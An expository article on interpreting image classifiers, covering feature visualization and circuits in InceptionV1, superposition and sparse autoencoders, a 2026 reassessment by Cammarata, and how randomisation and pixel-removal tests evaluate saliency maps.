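Network Dissection names a unit by comparing it with photographs, so the name depends on what those photographs contain. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a boat on water, the unit may detect boats, water or the line where the two meet. Researchers can narrow this down by generating an image that activates the unit, or by reading the weights that connect it to other units. They developed both approaches largely on InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 also called GoogLeNet. Most of its layers are labelled from 3a, near the pixels, to 5b, near the class scores.

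### A picture made for one unit

Simonyan and colleagues produced their synthetic goose by changing pixels to raise a class score. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, did the same for units inside InceptionV1. Their method starts from random noise and repeats the step

new image = old image + η × gradient of a_k,

where a_k is the value of unit k added up over its feature map and η sets the size of the step. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient consists of the filter's own weights, and the noise gradually turns into the filter's pattern. In deeper layers the gradient changes along with the image, so the method has to compute it again after every step. Most pictures in the article took 2,560 steps.

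The method adds details because they raise the unit's value, whereas much of the scene in a photograph may be there by coincidence. If the picture for the boat unit shows waves and no boat, the unit probably detects water.

Without further constraints, however, the resulting image is mostly noise, with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but hardly occur in photographs. The causes are not fully clear, but pooling seems to contribute, as do filters that move several pixels at a time. For example, a filter with weights +1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time gives 1 at every position on a row of pixels that alternates between 1 and 0. If the row shifts by one pixel, the filter gives −1 everywhere, which the network sets to zero. Fine stripes can therefore activate a unit just because they line up with the filter's steps.

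One remedy is to shift, scale and rotate the image at random before each step. In the article, the image was shifted by up to 16 pixels, scaled by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees, and shifted a second time by up to 8 pixels. A shift of one pixel removes the effect of the stripes but not that of a beak. Another remedy is to blur the image or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes static but also weakens real edges. The most realistic pictures come from using a second network that has learned what photographs look like, but it is then hard to tell which details come from that network and which from the classifier.

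Even a clean picture may show only part of what a unit detects. The picture for one unit in layer 4a contained two eyes below a downward curve, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the common element was the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. But the penalty can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

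### Reading a curve detector from its weights

A picture shows what activates a unit but not how the network computes that activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that the weights between two units can be interpreted once one knows what both units detect. They call a set of such units and the weights between them a circuit.

The main example is a family of units in layer 3b that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at one orientation. These units receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each 3b unit. If both prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The 3b unit therefore reaches a high value when the earlier detector finds matching pieces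 all along the curve.

A smaller grid with invented weights shows the arithmetic. It connects a simple detector for arches to a later one:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large arch gives the simple detector a value of 1 at the top and on both sides, so the later unit receives 3. A straight line across the centre row activates the simple detector only weakly, say 0.3 at each place, so the later unit receives 0.6. A bowl shape activates the simple detector for upside-down arches instead, whose weights are −1 where the table has 1. The bowl passes through two of these places, so the later unit receives −2 and its value is zero.

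In InceptionV1, too, curves of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve. The pattern of weights rotates from one member of the family to the next, so the same explanation applies to all. This explanation leaves out many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not know. They also merged two successive layers of weights into one grid, which ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

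A circuit for detecting dog heads spans four layers of InceptionV1. One path detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. Later units respond to both. The network keeps the two orientations separate before combining them. For example, units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. A heat map of the same dog would highlight the head even if the network instead detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

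### Checks on the curve detectors

Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that the units detect curves, because an explanation that fits the weights could still be wrong. Pictures optimised to activate the units showed curves, as did the ImageNet photographs that activated them most. Photographs that activated the units moderately tended to show imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. The researchers also tested artificial drawings, in which they could vary the angle, curvature and background separately. The units responded to curves near the expected angle, but did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose.

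The other evidence comes from the connections. The weights into the units are arranged to detect curves, and the units that receive their output detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation, and the result behaved much like the original units. This is the most demanding check, because a description that only fit the photographs that activate the unit most strongly would not be enough to rebuild it.

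Together, these checks are strong evidence that the units detect curves, but they do not rule out that something else occasionally activates the units too. The researchers also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal. It is hard to check thousands of units this thoroughly. A curve is easy to draw at every angle, but showing a dog's head at every angle requires a three-dimensional model.

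### One unit for cat faces and car fronts

This way of reading weights works only if each unit detects one thing. Unit 55 in layer 4e (4e:55) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these have nothing in common, because the optimised pictures contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They call such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them may stand for any of 25 connections.

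To explain why such units exist, Olah and colleagues pointed to a circuit for cars. A unit in layer 4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this signal over several units that seem to detect mainly dogs, and has no separate car unit. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing did not look like a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. They called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves units. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, a later layer can still recover which of them is present.

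The saving has a geometric basis. Two units can represent two features without any overlap, one feature each. If their values may also be negative, they can represent three features that point in directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), ship = (−0.5, −0.87).

To recover a feature, a later unit multiplies the two values by the matching entries of that feature's direction, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero. A photograph of a cat produces the values (1, 0). The "cat" unit then computes 1, and the "car" and "ship" units compute −0.5, which becomes 0. A photograph of a cat and a car produces (0.5, 0.87), and the "cat" and "car" units each compute only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together. The number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units, so the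 number of features can quickly outgrow the number of units.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with single units. The rotation experiment on AlexNet produced this misalignment by design, without any shortage of units.

### Sparse autoencoders

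If the network does store features in combinations of units, a second network may be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of values a from one layer, converts it into a longer list of features f, and tries to reconstruct the original values from them:

f = max(0, E × a + b)

a′ = D × f + c.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

|a − a′|² + λ × (sum of all entries of f).

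The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero for any one image. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn the two mixed values back into separate features for cats, cars and ships.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the network's early layers. The method split some polysemantic units into parts that each responded to fewer things. It also found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family, which Olah and colleagues had described as covering every orientation.

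The additional curve detectors are weaker evidence for superposition than the split units. A curve whose angle lies between those of two neighbouring units partially activates both. An autoencoder can learn a separate feature for this joint activity, even if neither unit also responds to something unrelated. Splitting a unit into unrelated parts is closer to what the theory predicts, but Gorton's results concern early layers, and the best-known examples of mixed units come from later layers.

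### Cammarata's reassessment

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, rejected its account of both examples. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata calls "a working hypothesis", argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. It attributes the confusing units to faults in the network's architecture, which overloaded the late layers, and to weak tools, which made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

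The main evidence comes from retraining. Researchers could originally interpret almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer. After architectural improvements, with the same training data and size, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of last-layer units easy to interpret. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, the improved network was a ConvNeXt, which has residual connections. These carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. In the original InceptionV1, anything a later layer needs has to pass through the units of every layer in between, which may be why the late units became overloaded.

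This comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network was too small for the number of things in ImageNet, since neither its size nor the data changed. But residual connections give information another route, so they may have relieved a shortage of room within each layer. If so, overloaded layers and superposition would conflict less as explanations than the essay suggests. Finding readable units in a different architecture also doesn't by itself establish what the mixed units in the old one were doing.

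Cammarata therefore also compared versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all remained broadly readable. Small versions had one unit for cars in general, while large ones had different units for particular kinds of car. DeepTech also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network. Units for broader shapes, such as continuous curves and closed rings, replaced the units for curves at particular angles. The new units did not respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

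The smaller networks are direct evidence against the claim that a shortage of units leads to arbitrary mixtures. The test with 10 units is less conclusive, because it used layer 3b, where the curve detectors are. Superposition should be most useful for features that rarely occur together, such as cats and cars. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so a network would gain little from storing them in superposition.

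Cammarata also reinterprets the two examples. In this interpretation, 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat and fox faces contain this shape, as do some car fronts, flames and jets of water, and round shapes lower the unit's value. This contradicts *Zoom In*, which had ruled out a shared feature. A V explains the flames and water better than a list of cats and cars does, though it is less obvious how it explains the furry legs. Drawings like those used to test the curve detectors would be a good test here. If Cammarata is right, a plain V without fur or metal should activate the unit, and the same V with rounded corners should activate it much less.

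The other difficulty is the whiskers in the old pictures. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the optimisation tends to drift towards them, adding whiskers and fur to raise the unit's value further. Cammarata's newer pictures stay closer to the way real photographs activate the network. Still, the older method would not have kept adding whiskers unless they raised the unit's value. The disagreement is thus partly about whether to count everything that can raise that value or only what raises it in photographs.

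The car circuit was the only example of superposition that *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata knows of no other in the published literature. If the network had spread its car signal across dog units, some later unit would have to recover it from that combination, and Cammarata found none that does. 高 reports that switching units off and tracing gradients suggested that the supposed dog units detect whether something faces the camera and has two symmetrical sides. This is true of both a car seen from the front and a dog looking at the photographer, and the signal then goes to both car and dog circuits.

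For most of the remaining mixed units, Cammarata proposes what the essay calls recursive generalisation. A unit starts by responding to one thing, then extends to related things, then to things related to those. One example is a unit that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow or round things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the unit made no sense.

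This explanation is risky because a determined observer can connect almost any two things by a few such steps. It can be tested by checking whether the intermediate steps appear in the right order during training, or whether they predict new images that activate the unit. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds in the units examined during training. The least readable units in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 had also spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

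Early replies mostly concerned the essay's broader claims about AI models, not InceptionV1. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question. DeepTech also points out that superposition has its own theoretical and experimental support, so the essay does not refute it in general. For InceptionV1, the new work has made the car circuit and 4e:55 much weaker examples of superposition, but Gorton's split units still need an explanation.

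### What people can predict from the pictures

Both readings of 4e:55 rely partly on generated pictures, so it matters how well such pictures help people understand a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw example pictures for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were pictures generated by optimisation, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs from the dataset, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster and more confidently.

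The optimised pictures were therefore informative, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with ordinary photographs. The comparison somewhat favours the photographs, because the test images were photographs too. For example, a participant who has seen nine photographs of boats can pick the new boat without knowing whether the unit detects the hull or the water.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task in which this kind of matching helps less. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The results were:

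| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% (±3) |
| Optimised pictures | 68% (±4) |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66 to 67% (±3) |

Even without examples, people did better than guessing, perhaps because covering the main object often has the largest effect. Optimised pictures raised their accuracy by eight percentage points, but had no clear advantage over photographs. This is a problem for the main argument in *Feature Visualization*, that optimisation separates what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If people could use the pictures to make that distinction, they should have done clearly better with them than with photographs.

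In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about units in nine networks and found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Neither a larger network nor more training data helped. Some of the nine had residual connections, one of the improvements in Cammarata's retrained network. These results do not directly contradict Cammarata's figure of 99 to 100%, because that figure concerns the last layer and relies on newer tools. But the figure is a judgement about how readable the units are, whereas the experiments measured whether people could predict what the units do. Running the same task on the retrained network's units would show whether its descriptions are as useful to other people.

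Optimised pictures may help so little partly because the network processes them in an unusual way. A picture and a photograph can both give a unit a high value while activating different units in the layers before it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that a standard network processes optimised pictures very differently from natural images. They also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its optimised pictures are misleading. Even in an unaltered network, then, a picture of whiskers may show one way to activate 4e:55 without showing how a photograph of a cat activates it.

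## Tests of whether a heat map depends on the network

Like an optimised picture of a unit, a heat map can look convincing and still mislead. A map that outlines a bird may get its shape from the photograph rather than from anything the network has learned. Researchers check for this by damaging the network to see whether the map changes, or by removing the highlighted pixels to see whether the class score changes. These checks have exposed faults in popular methods, but the results depend heavily on how researchers run them.

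### Heat maps made from gradients

The plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the class score. These maps usually look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the photograph, computing a gradient map for each copy and averaging the maps.

Ordinary backpropagation stops the gradient at every unit whose negative value the network set to zero. Guided backpropagation also stops the gradient wherever it is negative, which produces a crisp, detailed image.

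Integrated gradients deals with a different problem. Suppose a pixel raises the score from 0 to 1 as its brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and has no further effect above that. At full brightness its gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map shows it as irrelevant, although the score would fall to 0 without it. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, usually black, to the photograph x:

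IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1, so the pixel gets credit for the whole score. With many pixels, the credits add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

The choice of baseline affects the heat map. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a value of 0, because x_i − x̄_i is 0, even if the classifier relies on a woodpecker's black feathers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on a choice like this, and that studies should report it. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

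The speckle also depends on the network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this training made the plain gradient map cleaner but the network less accurate. An index that is higher when fewer pixels dominate the map rose from 0.49 to 0.68, while accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%.

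### Random weights and shuffled labels

If a network with random weights produces the same map as a trained one, the map cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, starting with the block nearest the class scores, until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing.

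Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. This affects the experiments in which Selvaraju and colleagues showed Guided Grad-CAM pictures to crowd workers, because the fine detail in those pictures came from guided backpropagation.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks, and the rank correlation between the maps stayed high when they ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel values. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the product is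 zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the network's weights are.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. A network can reach over 95% accuracy on these images by memorising them, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. They compared the maps of a network trained on the shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, so someone looking only at that map could easily believe that the network had learned to read digits.

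The maps that changed least looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution, using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter whose positive outputs add up to the score. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive output. Pixels across a plain sky share the same pattern of positive outputs and therefore have the same gradient. The pattern changes at the edge of a wing, so the edge stands out in the map, even when the weights are random. Such a map also highlights the edges of a beak, where a person expects the evidence to be, so it looks like a good explanation.

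### How guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. A small example shows how. Take a patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0), so a bright pixel beside a dark one. Four filters respond to it, two with the weights (1, 1) and two with the weights (1, −1). Suppose the gradients that arrive from the layers above are +1 and −1 for the first pair and +1 and −2 for the second. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies each filter by its gradient and adds up the results:

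1 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) − 2 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1).

Guided backpropagation leaves out the negative gradients:

1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (2, 0).

The second result is the original patch at twice the brightness. The filters that respond to a patch all resemble it at least slightly. Adding these filters with positive weights tends to cancel their differences and leave the patch. The higher layers only influence which of these filters are included in the sum, so the heat map is much the same for every class.

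Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the whole image in a small random network, while the plain gradient gives random noise. Smaller filters reduce the number needed, and about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours keep the error below 0.1. In a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image and loses some of the background. But for a photograph of a tabby cat, its map was still almost the same whichever class score they started from, whereas the plain gradient map changed greatly.

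### Objections to the randomisation test

The choice of images can distort the test. Most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre, and a digit is the only thing in its image. Maps from a trained network and a random one may therefore both highlight the object, even if the explanation method depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The trained network's maps, including those from guided backpropagation, highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs.

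So guided backpropagation does depend on training to some extent. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps from examples, and their tasks required the network to disregard a whole object. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the finding of Adebayo and colleagues applies, and the map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to show which method is better, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed it on the new tasks.

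Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so they get part of their good score for free. Smooth maps have the opposite problem. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps in the original experiment stayed about as similar to their starting point as those of guided backpropagation did, even though Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

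Starting the randomisation at the top of the network also leaves much of it intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights in the later layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map has to leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations are also likely to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit, one at least ten times as active as the other, and the more active group raises the unit's value. By the theorem of Binder and colleagues, the less active group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks with residual connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have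 stayed similar.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and LRP, which do badly in the randomisation test, predicted the effect of hiding image regions much better than plain or integrated gradients. They hid regions by blurring them, which removes edges and texture, so a method that draws edges may have had an advantage. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map responds to the weights.

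*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves with 99.4% accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between the original heat maps and the maps produced after each stage of randomisation.

| Randomised part | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.32 | 0.29 |
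| Whole network | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The classifier layer turns features into scores for particular diseases. Randomizing this layer had little effect on the SmoothGrad maps, so they probably give little information about why the network chose one disease over another. The maps depend on earlier layers, so they show more than the edges in an image. The test used only 40 images, all of apple leaves. It also ignored the signs of the SmoothGrad values, which makes high correlations more likely.

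### Removing the highlighted pixels

Removal tests change the image but not the network. The tests on tissue slides were deletion tests, which first remove the parts that the heat map ranks as most important. If the ranking is right, the predicted probability should fall quickly, making the area under the probability curve small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the area should be large.

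Suppose a photograph has four quarters that show a woodpecker's head, its wing, a branch and the sky. The network gives "woodpecker" a probability of 0.9 if it receives the head or the wing, and 0.1 otherwise. Map A ranks the quarters in the order head, wing, branch, sky. Map B wrongly puts the branch ahead of the wing. Deletion gives these curves:

| Quarters removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
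|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The four steps for map A have average heights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and each covers a quarter of the width, so the area is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40. Deletion correctly ranks map A as better. Insertion gives both maps 0.80, because restoring the head brings the probability back to 0.9. The two tests can therefore give different results without either being wrong. In the crop disease study, SmoothGrad did better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.29 against 0.39) but worse on insertion (0.76 against 0.78).

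The greater difficulty is that researchers have to replace the removed pixels with something. As with tissue slides, the network may react to a black or grey patch itself, because the patch is unlike anything in the training data.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this choice matters for a vision transformer that labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A transformer can exclude patches from its attention computation, so nothing has to replace them. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for this method and for three replacement values.

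| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, darker than any scan | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White, brighter than any scan | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| None, patches excluded | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients. When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out patches, it and the other methods did about as well as a random order. This is probably because black patches disrupt the network anywhere in the image, so even blacking them out at random quickly ruins the prediction. When the researchers excluded the patches instead, the methods clearly differed from random order.

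The ranking also depended on the curve. Rollout came first when only the first 30% of removals counted, and Grad-CAM came first on insertion. The confidence intervals of these two methods overlap, so the changes in first place are weak evidence that either is better. Their lead over HiResCAM on deletion is better supported with three of the four replacements, but not with black patches. The network was right in only 57% of cases, and an ordinary convolutional network has no equivalent way to exclude a patch.

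ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with the unfamiliar images differently. As *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, including the training images, and train a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy still drops, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones lack. According to Poolpol and colleagues, each combination of method and removal level needed five training runs, and several well-known methods did about as well as a random ranking.

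*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a later ROAR test on CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall much until 70% of them were gone. With Grad-CAM, it fell much earlier. However, retraining can hide which features the original network used. If the head and the wing carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are gone, even if the original network used only the head. *GANMEX* (2020) also points out that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it reveals more about the useful features of a dataset than about the network being explained.

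ROAR also favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) processed finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the network, but it often improved the ROAR score. A plausible reason is that ROAR removes whole areas when a map is blurry, and these are harder for a new network to fill in from neighbouring pixels than the scattered pixels removed when a map is speckled. Grad-CAM's good results may partly come from this, since its coarse grid always gives smooth maps.

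ROAD, a variant that avoids retraining, fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours so the image looks more natural. Song and colleagues found that blurry maps also score better on ROAD.

A removal score means little without the score of a random map under the same conditions, because random maps can do better than heat-map methods on some removal tests. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, compared many methods on VGG-16. On a removal measure called selectivity, where lower is better, a random map scored 3.57, integrated gradients 4.84 and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, 5.96. On pixel flipping over the first 20% of pixels, where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 1.85, the random map 1.59 and Grad-CAM++ 1.25.

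### Better overlap without better faithfulness

Many studies avoid these difficulties by measuring how well a map overlaps an object or tumour that a person has outlined. This is easy to compute, but it only measures agreement with the person. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), for example, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour in brain scans, once normally and once with an extra loss term that favours consistent Grad-CAM maps. Flipping a scan, for instance, should also flip its map.

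| Measure | Normal training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point lies on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the highlight on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the insertion and deletion tests showed no consistent gain in faithfulness. The differences in these scores were no larger than the variation between the five parts of the data, so faithfulness may not have changed. Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, although the brightest point of the map lay on the tumour in fewer than 13% of those scans. Either the networks relied on other parts of the scan or the Grad-CAM maps were inaccurate, and measuring the overlap between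 map and tumour cannot distinguish these explanations.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with between 7 and 303 million weights on images of pets and two kinds of chest X-ray. It used five explanation methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. In most comparisons, the smaller network's maps located the relevant region as well as the larger network's, or better. Pretraining usually raised accuracy and made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently make them locate the region better.

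Some accurate networks had location scores close to zero. This is less surprising for collapsed lungs, where the outlined area averaged only 1.4% of the image, than it would be for a pet filling a third of the photograph.

### An impossibility theorem

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its values for that model are the sums of its values for the other two. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding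 a feature to many combinations of the others. The theorem applies to any moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

An image with a single pixel shows the basic problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and take two models:

S_A(x) = x and S_B(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 for the image, so a complete method must assign the pixel a value of 1 for both. But if the pixel darkens to 0.9, the first model's score falls to 0.90 and the second's rises to 1.08. Because the explanation is the same for both models, a reader can't tell from it whether darkening the pixel will lower or raise the score.

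Bilodeau and colleagues show that similar failures affect practical tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on a misleading feature. They propose defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to test it. In the example, running the model once with the darker pixel is enough to answer the question.

The theorem proves only that these methods can fail. It does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete and would correctly distinguish the two models near x = 1. Exact sums can be informative when a model is simple enough, as with CAM on networks that end in global average pooling.

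*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a bird's crown and throat are always red together. One network may rely on the crown and an equally accurate one on the throat, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them. A fixed ranking can avoid being wrong about either network only if it leaves the order of the two features open. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

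### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because many explanation methods give plausible results for networks with random weights. Besides heat maps, its examples include sparse autoencoders, which other researchers found to yield seemingly meaningful features in random transformers.

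The paper proposes a random network as a routine control. Suppose 62% of a map's highlight falls on the bird. Researchers could give the same network 100 different sets of random weights and compute the map for each. If the share on the bird never exceeds 60%, the probability of reaching 62% would be about 1% if training made no difference. If random weights often reach 65%, the original 62% is no evidence that the network learned anything about birds. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with each other, whereas this control applies to any number a study reports. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained network to find out which part of the training a result depends on.

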